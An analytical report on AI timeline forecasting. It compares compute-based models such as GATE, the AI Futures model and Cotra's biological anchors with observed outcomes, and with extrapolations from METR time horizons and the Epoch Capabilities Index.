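Epoch AI's *GATE* is an integrated assessment model, a type that climate economists use to link emissions, warming and the economy. In *GATE*, spending on chips and research produces effective compute, and each task in the economy becomes automatable once effective compute passes that task's threshold. Automated and human work then combine into national output, part of which pays for more chips. Davidson's investors react when automation reaches a fixed level, but *GATE*'s investor looks ahead and chooses the path of spending that gives the best stream of consumption over time, subject to extra costs for building up too fast.

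The main inputs are the compute needed to automate every task, how much the thresholds vary among tasks, how easily one task can substitute for another, and the costs of rapid investment. Users set these inputs, so *GATE* gives a path for each scenario rather than a single range of dates.

*GATE* calculates investment, so its users don't have to guess it, but an error in the threshold for full automation then affects spending as well as capability. If the threshold is set too low, the model's investor expects large returns soon, buys more chips, and reaches the threshold even earlier. The investor also knows the thresholds, which no real company does. Real companies may hold back until they see results, in which case *GATE* puts too much of the spending in the early years.

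### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its current model in December 2025. In the model's three stages, AI automates coding, then the judgment needed to choose good experiments, and finally improves itself with little human help. The forecasters date the first stage partly by extending METR's time-horizon trend. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines that stage's milestone, the *automated coder*, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

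The new model gave later dates than *AI 2027*, mainly because its makers lowered their estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. The model's median date for the automated coder was about 2031 with one set of inputs and late 2029 with those Daniel Kokotajlo preferred. The formulas were the same, so the gap of about two years came from the makers' different judgments about the inputs.

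Within three months, Kokotajlo's median had moved to mid-2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. A shift of well over a year in one quarter is large compared with the length of time being forecast, even though forecasters should revise their dates as evidence arrives.

A later update changed the formulas too. Davidson's model allows a year for new chip designs to enter production but no time for training a new AI, so a better algorithm takes effect at once. The AI Futures Project added a requirement that a model be trained before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Its forecasts assume that developers move as fast as technically possible, so they leave out political delays.

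### Disputes about the formulas

One critic of Davidson's model found that making the last tasks harder to automate could make investors wake up earlier. The critic raised the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and kept the requirement for 20% automation at 10³² FLOP, which widened the gap between them to seven orders of magnitude. In the model, investors then woke up about two and a half years sooner.

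The cause is a line of code that divides the gap, in orders of magnitude, into seven equal steps and places each of the other levels of automation a fixed number of steps below the top.

| Tasks automated | Steps below full automation | Original requirement (FLOP) | Requirement after the change (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 4 | 10³³·⁷ | 10³⁵ |
| 20% | 7 | 10³² | 10³² |
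| 10% | 8.5 | 10³¹·¹ | 10³⁰·⁵ |
| 5% | 9.5 | 10³⁰·⁶ | 10²⁹·⁵ |

Stretching the steps above 20% also stretches those below it, so the early levels become easier. The requirement for 6% automation falls by about one order of magnitude, or two and a half years of growth at the original rate. When the critic rewrote the code to fix the early levels relative to 20%, the wake-up date no longer moved, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson replied that if tasks bunch together above 20%, we should expect them to do so below it too. Either rule is defensible, but the Monte Carlo draws don't vary the rule because it is not an input.

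The same critic questioned one of Davidson's main lessons, that a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner if the difficulty of reaching it stays the same. The model gives this result because a wider gap lets weaker systems start helping with research earlier. This assumes that nothing else changes, but whatever makes the gap wide, such as work that resists automation, might also strengthen the bottlenecks in research. When the critic widened the gap, moved ρ from −0.5 to −1.25 and removed the option of trading training compute for running compute, full automation came later. A sensitivity analysis that changes one input at a time cannot detect this.

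Another reviewer argued for a harsher parallelisation penalty, since rival companies and countries duplicate each other's secret research. Cutting the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation by five years, to 2045, with the best-guess inputs. Kokotajlo found that the same cut added three years with his preferred inputs and two with the aggressive ones, since the penalty slows progress over a shorter period when everything else is fast. He also objected that the penalty should not apply in full to an AI that doubles each researcher's speed, because that is not the same as doubling the number of researchers.

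The reviewer also objected that the model leaves out things such as a shortage of good training data and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which the reviewer thought would set chip production back by about 20 months. Adding such events would widen the range of dates, mostly on the late side.

A forecaster with dozens of adjustable inputs can also arrive at a plausible-looking date without intending to, by reconsidering the inputs when the result looks absurd and leaving them alone when it looks sensible. Using other people's measurements limits this. The growth rates in the 2025 re-run came from Epoch AI's data, and they moved the date by five years in a direction Davidson had not chosen. The 2.5% figure for present automation, which moved the date further, was the analyst's own judgment.

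Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders challenge the assumptions of such models, publish sensitivity analyses, and check predictions against outcomes as they arrive, the way climate modellers do. So far the forecasters have mostly done this themselves. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2026 that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed described in its *AI 2027* scenario, which would shift the scenario's end-of-2027 events to between spring 2028 and early 2029.

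## Compute-based capability forecasts made before 2023 and what happened

Simulations such as Davidson's are too new to check fully against events, but they extend Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated when a developer would be able to afford enough compute to train transformative AI. Most of Cotra's inputs can now be compared with what happened. Davidson's model and *GATE* set their compute requirements by the same method as Cotra's report, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

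### The biological-anchors forecast

Cotra posted her draft report online in September 2020. In the accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked readers not to share it widely, because many of the numbers were still changing and some might be wrong. The report came with a program that let readers replace her values with their own.

The forecast compares the compute needed to train transformative AI, which falls as methods improve, with the compute a developer can afford, which rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The forecast date is the year in which the two meet.

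Cotra estimated the requirement from six "biological anchors", all of which depend on an estimate of the computing done by the human brain.

| Anchor | What it draws on | Requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Halves every | Lowest value allowed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ |
| Short horizon | The brain's computing power, for tasks of seconds | 10³¹ | 3 years | 3 × 10²⁹ |
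| Genome | Information in the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Medium horizon | The brain's computing power, for longer tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Long horizon | The brain's computing power, for tasks of years | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | Computation by all animals over evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10³⁶ |

Each requirement is the median of a wide distribution. Cotra spread 90% of the weight over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low, according to Epoch AI's summary of the method. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* reports that the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

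Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, after which spending would level off at about 1% of the largest national economy. Cotra also assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, collected these assumptions from the report and reran the model. With Cotra's best guesses, the chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

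Retellings of the forecast give slightly different medians. Scott Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*, gives 2052, and his later essay gives 2053. Cotra's own median, which also took other considerations into account, was about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalls that she also gave transformative AI about a 15% chance by 2036.

### Spending, price and run length

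GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost roughly $390 million to train by the estimate given earlier, so Cotra's $1 billion forecast was about 0.4 orders of magnitude too high for that run.

The price forecast is harder to score because Cotra changed it. The 2020 version used the rental price of Nvidia's V100 chip and assumed training runs would achieve a third of its rated speed. In 2022, Cotra noted that the newer A100 offered two to three times as much compute per dollar, that large companies paid half to a third of the rental price, and that runs now achieved about half of rated speed. Hadshar lists the updated forecast for 2025 as 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Together, the three corrections raise the forecast by a factor of 6 to 13.5, so the original must have been about 3 to 6 × 10¹⁷. GPT-4.5's estimated compute and cost imply 5 × 10¹⁷, which means the original forecast was about right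 and the updated one was more than seven times too high.

However, the forecast's score depends on how the analyst calculates FLOP per dollar. An H100 bought for $30,000 and run at full rated speed for three years would deliver 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, close to the updated forecast. Real runs achieve much less than rated speed, and companies that rent chips also pay for the owner's other costs and profit.

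Multiplying Cotra's spending forecast of $1 billion by the original price of compute gives a run of 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Grok 4, the largest known run of that year, used about 5 × 10²⁶. Cotra forecast the physical compute of the largest run almost exactly, five years ahead, although the spending figure alone was somewhat high. The forecast was more accurate than back-tests of industrial laws would suggest, since chip prices alone carry an estimated five-year error of 0.43 orders of magnitude.

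In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander agrees that Cotra came close on spending and price, but adds that she left out the length of training runs. A company that owns its chips can get more FLOP from them by training for longer. The omission matters less in Cotra's formula, where the spending figure includes the cost of a longer run, than it would in a forecast that starts from the number of chips a company owns. Growth from longer runs is temporary, since developers seldom want to tie up their chips for more than a few months.

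### Algorithmic efficiency

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She also cited programs that solve optimisation problems, whose running time halved every 13 months, and a colleague's reading of a 2013 study of six fields, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

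She then lengthened these times to between 2 and 3.5 years, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow, well-defined test but nobody can yet measure progress toward transformative AI. The longer times imply a gain of 22% to 41% a year, which Alexander rounds to 30%. He puts the observed gain at 200% a year, or a factor of three.

The forecast rate of 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold gain over five years, while a threefold yearly gain compounds to 243-fold. The forecast was too low by a factor of 65, or 1.8 OOMs. If Cotra had used the image-recognition rate unchanged, she would have forecast a 13-fold gain, so her downward adjustment accounts for about 0.6 OOM of the error. The remaining 1.3 OOMs come from using image recognition as a guide to language models. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already made the easiest gains,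 while the hardest tasks left much more room for improvement.

The observed rate is disputed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score on a broad index of tests has fallen by a weighted average of 1.76 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. By that measure, Cotra's five-year error would be more than 8 OOMs. However, the method compares the most efficient models at each score, so the estimate includes the effect of everything developers do to raise scores, such as training on material that resembles the tests.

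*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* instead estimates how much individual inventions have contributed. In one group, it attributes a two- to threefold gain to models that use only part of their parameters for each token, less than 1.5-fold in total to five other design changes, and perhaps twofold to further tricks, which together make at most about ninefold. The essay covers other groups too, but such itemised estimates add up to much less progress than the trend in test scores suggests. Cotra's rate was too low by most measures, but the size of her error depends on which measure matters for transformative AI.

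### From growth rates to dates

Alexander describes the task as crossing twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs), from GPT-3's roughly 10²³ FLOP to about 10³⁵, close to the medium-horizon anchor. Dividing 12 by the number of OOMs that effective compute grows each year gives the waiting time in years.

| Growth of effective compute | OOMs a year | Years to cross 12 OOMs | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
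| 2.5-fold a year | 0.40 | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 0.56 | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 1.03 | 12 | 2032 |

The last rate is the observed one in Alexander's essay, a 3.6-fold annual gain in physical compute times a threefold gain from better methods. He also says Cotra and Davidson expected total growth of 3.6-fold a year, but Cotra's inputs support 2.5. In her forecast, after 2025, spending doubles every 2 to 2.5 years, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and the amount of compute required halves every 2 to 3.5 years. Together, these multiply to growth of 2.1- to 2.6-fold a year.

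Before 2025, her forecast grows much faster, about sevenfold a year, because spending doubles every six months. The average over the 2020s is about fourfold a year. Any single rate simplifies the forecast, because its growth slows over time.

Putting the observed rate into the old formula resembles the test in which climate scientists corrected old projections for actual emissions, but those scientists could then compare the corrected projections with measured temperatures. Transformative AI has not arrived, so the 2032 date shows what Cotra's method would have predicted with a better growth rate but cannot confirm the method.

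### Whether one wrong number spoiled the forecast

Alexander concludes that the model was sound but that one misjudged input ruined its forecast. He writes that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to the dates people now expect.

Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress complicate this claim. For the medium-horizon anchor, better methods could cut the requirement by at most a factor of 1,000, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. At her rate of one halving every two years, methods would reach that limit in 2040. A $100 billion run that year would buy about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP at her original prices, a tenth of the reduced requirement. Cheaper chips and slowly rising budgets would then close the gap in the late 2040s.

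If methods improved threefold a year instead, they would reach the limit in 2026, but developers would still have to wait until the late 2040s for the remaining compute. The faster rate brings the date forward only if the forecaster also removes the limit, in which case the same calculation gives about 2032.

Two other findings fit this calculation. When Hadshar made the halving time 1.7 times longer in a version of the model with other forecasters' inputs, the results barely changed. *Moore's Law*, a page that reprints part of Alexander's 2022 review, also recounts a debate that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, imagined with Open Philanthropy in 2021. In it, Open Philanthropy replies that the model "isn't very sensitive" to its algorithmic term. A sensitivity analysis that varied only the rate could have supported that reply while missing the assumption that mattered.

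Critics of Alexander's retrospective on the forum LessWrong argue that the hard part was estimating the compute requirement, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. They object especially to the evolution anchor, because more than 90% of the computation it counts took place in nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have little to do with how humans evolved. They see no reason to trust the other estimates from a method that produces this one. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, hardly changes the result.

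The table below compares the anchors with recent growth. It starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. Multiplying by 243 to account for five years of better methods gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. The table then projects that total forward at the observed growth rate of 10.7-fold a year.

| Anchor | Year in which the largest run reaches its median |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2027 |
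| Genome | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2037 |

The largest training runs have passed the lifetime anchor's median without producing transformative AI, so that anchor was probably too low. Alexander also considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. No training run has yet been large enough to test the other four.

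The table also shows why the two sides can disagree so strongly. The requirements from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP span 13 years at the observed growth rate, but 33 years at 2.5-fold a year. Faster growth reduces how far a mistaken anchor shifts the forecast date, so Alexander's defence of the anchors depends on growth that Cotra did not foresee.

Alexander cites the re-run of Davidson's model as evidence for his view, but it gives the critics some support. With faster growth alone, the re-run gave a date of late 2034. The date moved to about 2030 only after the analyst also lowered the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude.

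### Objections from before the results came in

Yudkowsky had objected to the method itself. He argued that evolution and human engineers design things so differently that the computation one used is a poor guide to what the other will need. He also expected the decisive advances to be new paradigms, which a smooth rate of algorithmic progress cannot represent. *Bio Anchors*, another reprint from the 2022 review, includes one of his tests. The model implied that methods had become about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning. If so, researchers using the older methods with 50 times as much compute should have been able to match anything achieved in 2021, which Yudkowsky thought plainly false.

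Alexander thinks no such shift has occurred since 2020. The nearest candidate is the use of extra compute when a model answers, which grew quickly in 2024, but he judges its effect too small to show up on a scale of many orders of magnitude. Some of the LessWrong critics say it is the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because it raised capability without a matching increase in training compute. Others reply that running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person. GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, supports the first group. But the change added a second way to turn compute into capability without making the first obsolete, so it was a smaller shift than the airplane, which made earlier flying machines obsolete.

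Yudkowsky also reasoned that if the existing approach would pay off only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first. His expectation of earlier dates looks good so far, though the reason is that the existing approach advanced faster than Cotra had expected.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model could depend mainly on one or two inputs, chiefly targeting the assumption that Moore's law would continue and using algorithmic progress as a secondary example. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right about the general point. In a related criticism in 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used fixed values instead of distributions for the halving times of price and algorithmic requirements. With two more years of data than Cotra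 had, he also guessed correctly that algorithmic progress would be faster than the model assumed.

Distributions would have helped only if Cotra had made them very wide. She assumed a gain of 0.11 OOMs a year, and the observed gain was 0.48. A standard deviation of 0.15 (the figure in the worked example of a chain) around her value would have implied about a 1% chance of a gain at least that large. The studies she cited ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, so the observed gain was outside even the range of the published evidence. A wide enough distribution would have had to allow for language models behaving differently from anything in those studies.

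Cotra brought her median forward to 2040 in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. She attributed the change largely to further thought and discussion, and the revisions included the lower starting price described above. Some readers suspect social pressure. They think that if Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress in the report, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date, and they note that her later revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Alexander finds this less likely, because Cotra had only one good study of algorithmic progress in machine learning to work from. Kokotajlo has described a milder version of the same difficulty. He got a median of about 2030 when he put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet, and he says that exploring the model changed his intuitions, although intuition is still central to how he chooses the values.

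### Superforecasters on the same inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its participants predicted some of the inputs to Cotra's model without using the model itself, so their forecasts are a useful comparison. Of the 169 participants, 80 were *superforecasters*, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests.

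| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost afterwards | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years (image recognition only) |

By 2023, a training run had cost more than the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024. GPT-4.5's estimated cost is 11 times their figure. Cotra's forecast, made two years before theirs, was 2.6 times too high. Many superforecasters had applied a modest multiplier to current costs, and some argued that costs had stayed near $10 million for several years. Cotra had instead asked how much a large company could afford if it saw a strong reason to spend.

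Poor data also contributed to the errors. Many participants used an outdated Wikipedia article on the price of computing, and one team reported that five of its eight forecasters had relied on faulty data. As a result, some participants predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying.

Feeding the superforecasters' median inputs into Cotra's model moved its median date to about 2090. Their most optimistic inputs gave about 2065. Hadshar found that spending growth accounted for more of the difference from Cotra's own median than any other input with a forecast. Cotra's largest error so far, however, has been in algorithmic progress, so the input that matters most depends on whose values the analyst compares with hers.

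The superforecasters did not accept the model's conclusions either. With their inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median forecast in a survey after the tournament was 3.75%, using a definition that required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected a supercomputer costing about $10 million to match it by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. The hardware forecast has done well. An H100 costs $30,000 and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so $1,000 worth of one already provides about three times the speed he forecast for 2030.

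Human-level AI did not follow in 2010. Moravec's threshold was the speed needed to run a brain-like program, and he did not separately estimate the compute needed to create one. A computer running at 10¹³ operations per second for 30 years performs about 10²² operations. GPT-3 used more than ten times as many in training and still fell far short of human ability. Moravec's good forecast of computing power was therefore little help in predicting AI capability, because he left out the steps in between.

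In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the brain's capacity, by about 2019. At the H100's price, $1,000 buys 1/600 of that. At the current improvement of 49% a year, hardware would reach his figure around 2040, two decades late. Yet *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that in about 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, both predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. That date falls within the range Alexander gives for the current discussion, the late 2020s to the 2040s.

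Kurzweil's hardware forecast was almost three orders of magnitude too optimistic. If human-level AI still arrives in the late 2020s, as he predicted, then he also overestimated the computing power it requires. The two errors will have largely cancelled, as errors in the forcing and the response did in the climate projections of the early 1970s.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of test results can be checked in a few years, rather than the decades needed for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden fitted curves to the scores of GPT-3 and its smaller versions on standard benchmarks as a function of each model's loss. He then used scaling laws to translate loss into compute, and so forecast what larger models would score and roughly what they would cost.

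In 2023 Finnveden added two much larger models to the charts, Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. Neither company had published its model's loss or compute, so the models' positions on the horizontal axis depended on outside estimates. A poor match could mean that either the curve or the estimate of the model's size was wrong. This problem did not arise in 2020 because OpenAI had published the necessary numbers for GPT-3. The forecast is therefore harder to check than its precise form suggests, even though the models' scores are public.

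In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score any model would reach on several benchmarks by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasts did not depend on compute. The first results came in 2022.

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Error |
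|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 7% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.9 log-odds |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 0.4 log-odds |

The forecasters had not expected a score of 50% on MATH until 2025. Their one-year error was larger than the worked example's typical five-year error of 1.47 log-odds. Progress on the contest's two computer-vision benchmarks was closer to their expectations.

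A forecast from training compute would probably have missed the MATH result as well. Google's Minerva reached it after extra training on mathematical and scientific text, using worked steps and a vote among many attempts at each problem. These methods raise scores in ways that the link from compute to pretraining loss doesn't capture. Finnveden's approach had an advantage on tests like MMLU, where scores rise fairly steadily as loss falls, but neither it nor human judgment accounted for a new way of using the model.

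### Forecasts that no one can score yet

The amount of compute that transformative AI requires remains the largest unknown in Cotra's forecast. Her model predicts when that compute becomes affordable, not when someone builds the AI, so a late arrival could mean that her estimate of the requirement was too low or that developers had the compute but lacked something else. If effective compute keeps growing at the observed rate, the largest training runs will pass the medians of her genome and medium-horizon anchors by about 2031. If transformative AI has not been built by then, that would be weak evidence against those two anchors, because Cotra gave each a distribution several orders of magnitude wide.

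It is also too early to judge Cotra's spending forecast for the years after 2025. She expected growth to slow sharply once runs reached $1 billion, with spending then doubling about every two years. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. If they kept rising at that rate from GPT-4.5's $390 million, the largest run of 2030 would cost about $205 billion, roughly 36 times her forecast for that year. The first public cost estimates for runs trained in 2026 will begin to test her forecast, if developers or outside analysts can establish those costs.

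The arrival date of transformative AI may never show clearly which inputs were better. Cotra's model gave an 8% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 with her inputs and 3% with the superforecasters' inputs, so arrival by then would favour hers by less than three to one. If it has not arrived by then, the result will hardly distinguish the two versions, which gave that outcome probabilities of 92% and 97%.

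## Direct extrapolation of capability compared with modelling the chain

Cotra's 2020 forecast used chip prices, budgets and algorithmic efficiency. Her January 2026 forecast of the best AI model's time horizon at the end of that year used none of them. She started from the longest time horizon METR had measured, about five hours, and extrapolated the past growth in time horizons. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Because growth seemed to have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours.

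By March, Cotra (2026) considered her median forecast much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she noted that METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In November, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week. If that means 40 hours, Cotra's median was too low by a factor of 1.7 (0.22 OOM), and the result was at her 80th percentile.

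### The case for each method

Direct extrapolation has no intermediate quantities to get wrong, and changes that offset each other don't affect it. For example, better post-training made up for GPT-5's smaller training run, so a forecaster who extended past scores would have needed no correction. If compute affects later outcomes only through the score, the data-processing inequality implies that the score is at least as informative about those outcomes as compute is.

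In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas set out the main objection to extrapolating from past relations. Governments were using equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. In those data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect higher prices and adjust wages, and the old relation would no longer hold. Lucas concluded that a fitted relation can't predict the effect of a new policy if the policy changes the behaviour that produced the relation.

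The trend in time horizons has the same weakness, because horizons grew while developers were increasing their compute several-fold a year. Only a structural model can estimate the effect of a legal cap on training runs or a fall in investment. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines change with investment, because decision-makers tend to ignore forecasts that don't show how their choices affect outcomes.

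Lucas's remedy was to model things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences. The chain from computing power to AI capability has few of these. Even the effect of model size can change, and Zhang and colleagues found that its effect on the hardest MATH problems tripled within a few years. A chain of fitted links can therefore fail for the same reason as a fitted trend, and in more places.

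Including causes does not guarantee a better forecast. In 1983, the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared structural models of exchange rates with a forecast that rates would not change. Over periods of up to a year, the no-change forecast did at least as well, even though Meese and Rogoff gave the structural models the actual future values of their inputs.

Breaking a forecast into parts helps with some questions. In 1994, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong asked people to estimate unfamiliar quantities either directly or by multiplying several components. Multiplying components improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but otherwise it often made the estimates worse. The AI evidence fits this pattern. Few people have any intuition for the FLOP in a training run five years away, and Cotra's forecast from spending and price came very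 close. A benchmark score with a steady recent trend is much easier to guess, and the direct curves of Krajewski and colleagues predicted scores better than the two-stage method did.

### METR's time horizon

The AI Futures Project has called METR's time horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, lasting from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and the average time of the successful attempts became the task's length. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and the team fitted this curve to its results:

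chance of success = σ(β·(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizons, implying a β of about 0.86. An agent with a five-hour horizon would then succeed on about 35% of ten-hour tasks and 12% of 50-hour tasks.

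Kwa and colleagues trust the trend's growth rate more than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a set of tasks that is unusually easy for AI raises every model's horizon together and leaves the growth rate about the same. The growth rate depends much more on which years the analyst fits. In January, METR (2026) released a new version of its estimates, based on more tasks.

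| Estimate | Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR's November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

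The 95% interval for the first estimate is 166 to 240 days, and the estimates for recent years fall well outside it. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling tasks and runs, which does not allow for a change in the trend.

Recent growth has so far been the better guide. Claude Opus 4.5, with its five-hour horizon, came out in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra followed just over nine months later. By then, the horizon would have reached 13 hours if it had doubled every 207 days, or 45 hours if it had doubled every 89 days. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is much closer to 45 hours.

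The comparison is rough because long horizons are hard to measure. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. The 13-hour and 45-hour forecasts are therefore based on a different set of tasks from the result.

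A re-analysis that month also found the slope more reliable than the levels. METR treats human completion times as known exactly, but *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for failed attempts and for tasks with few or no successful ones. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR tested were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

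The error in levels matters less for dates. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace. Going from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours requires 5.6 doublings, which would take 17 months at 89 days per doubling and more than three years at 207 days.

The tasks also limit what the trend can predict. In the November update, METR found that models did worse on work that needs judgment than on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Kwa and colleagues had found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, but improved on them at a similar rate. Naam calculates that extrapolated horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.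 If horizons on real work followed the same trend with a delay, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace. Naam's data suggest that horizons on real work grow more slowly than the trend, in which case the gap will widen.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons cover mostly software tasks, whereas the ECI combines dozens of benchmarks in many subjects. It uses item response theory, which Epoch AI describes as a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. For each model and benchmark,

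expected score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model tested only on hard benchmarks and one tested only on easy ones can share a scale if results from other models link the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150.

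Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. A forecast that extended the earlier rate from April 2024 would have been about 17 points too low by September 2026, more than a year of progress at the new rate. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has held fairly steady.

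The change of pace is itself an estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* presents detecting accelerations as one use of its method, but the test assumes that growth changes on a single date. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual, so any single date may be partly a product of the test.

GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall in September, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts it at 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, a gap equal to about five months of average progress. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but led on software with 167. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led in November. That month Epoch AI also rebuilt the index with a Bayesian model to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models.

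Predicting a score on a particular benchmark from the index requires one more conversion. For each benchmark, Epoch AI publishes a curve that converts an index value into an expected score. The steeper the curve, the more an error in the index changes the predicted score.

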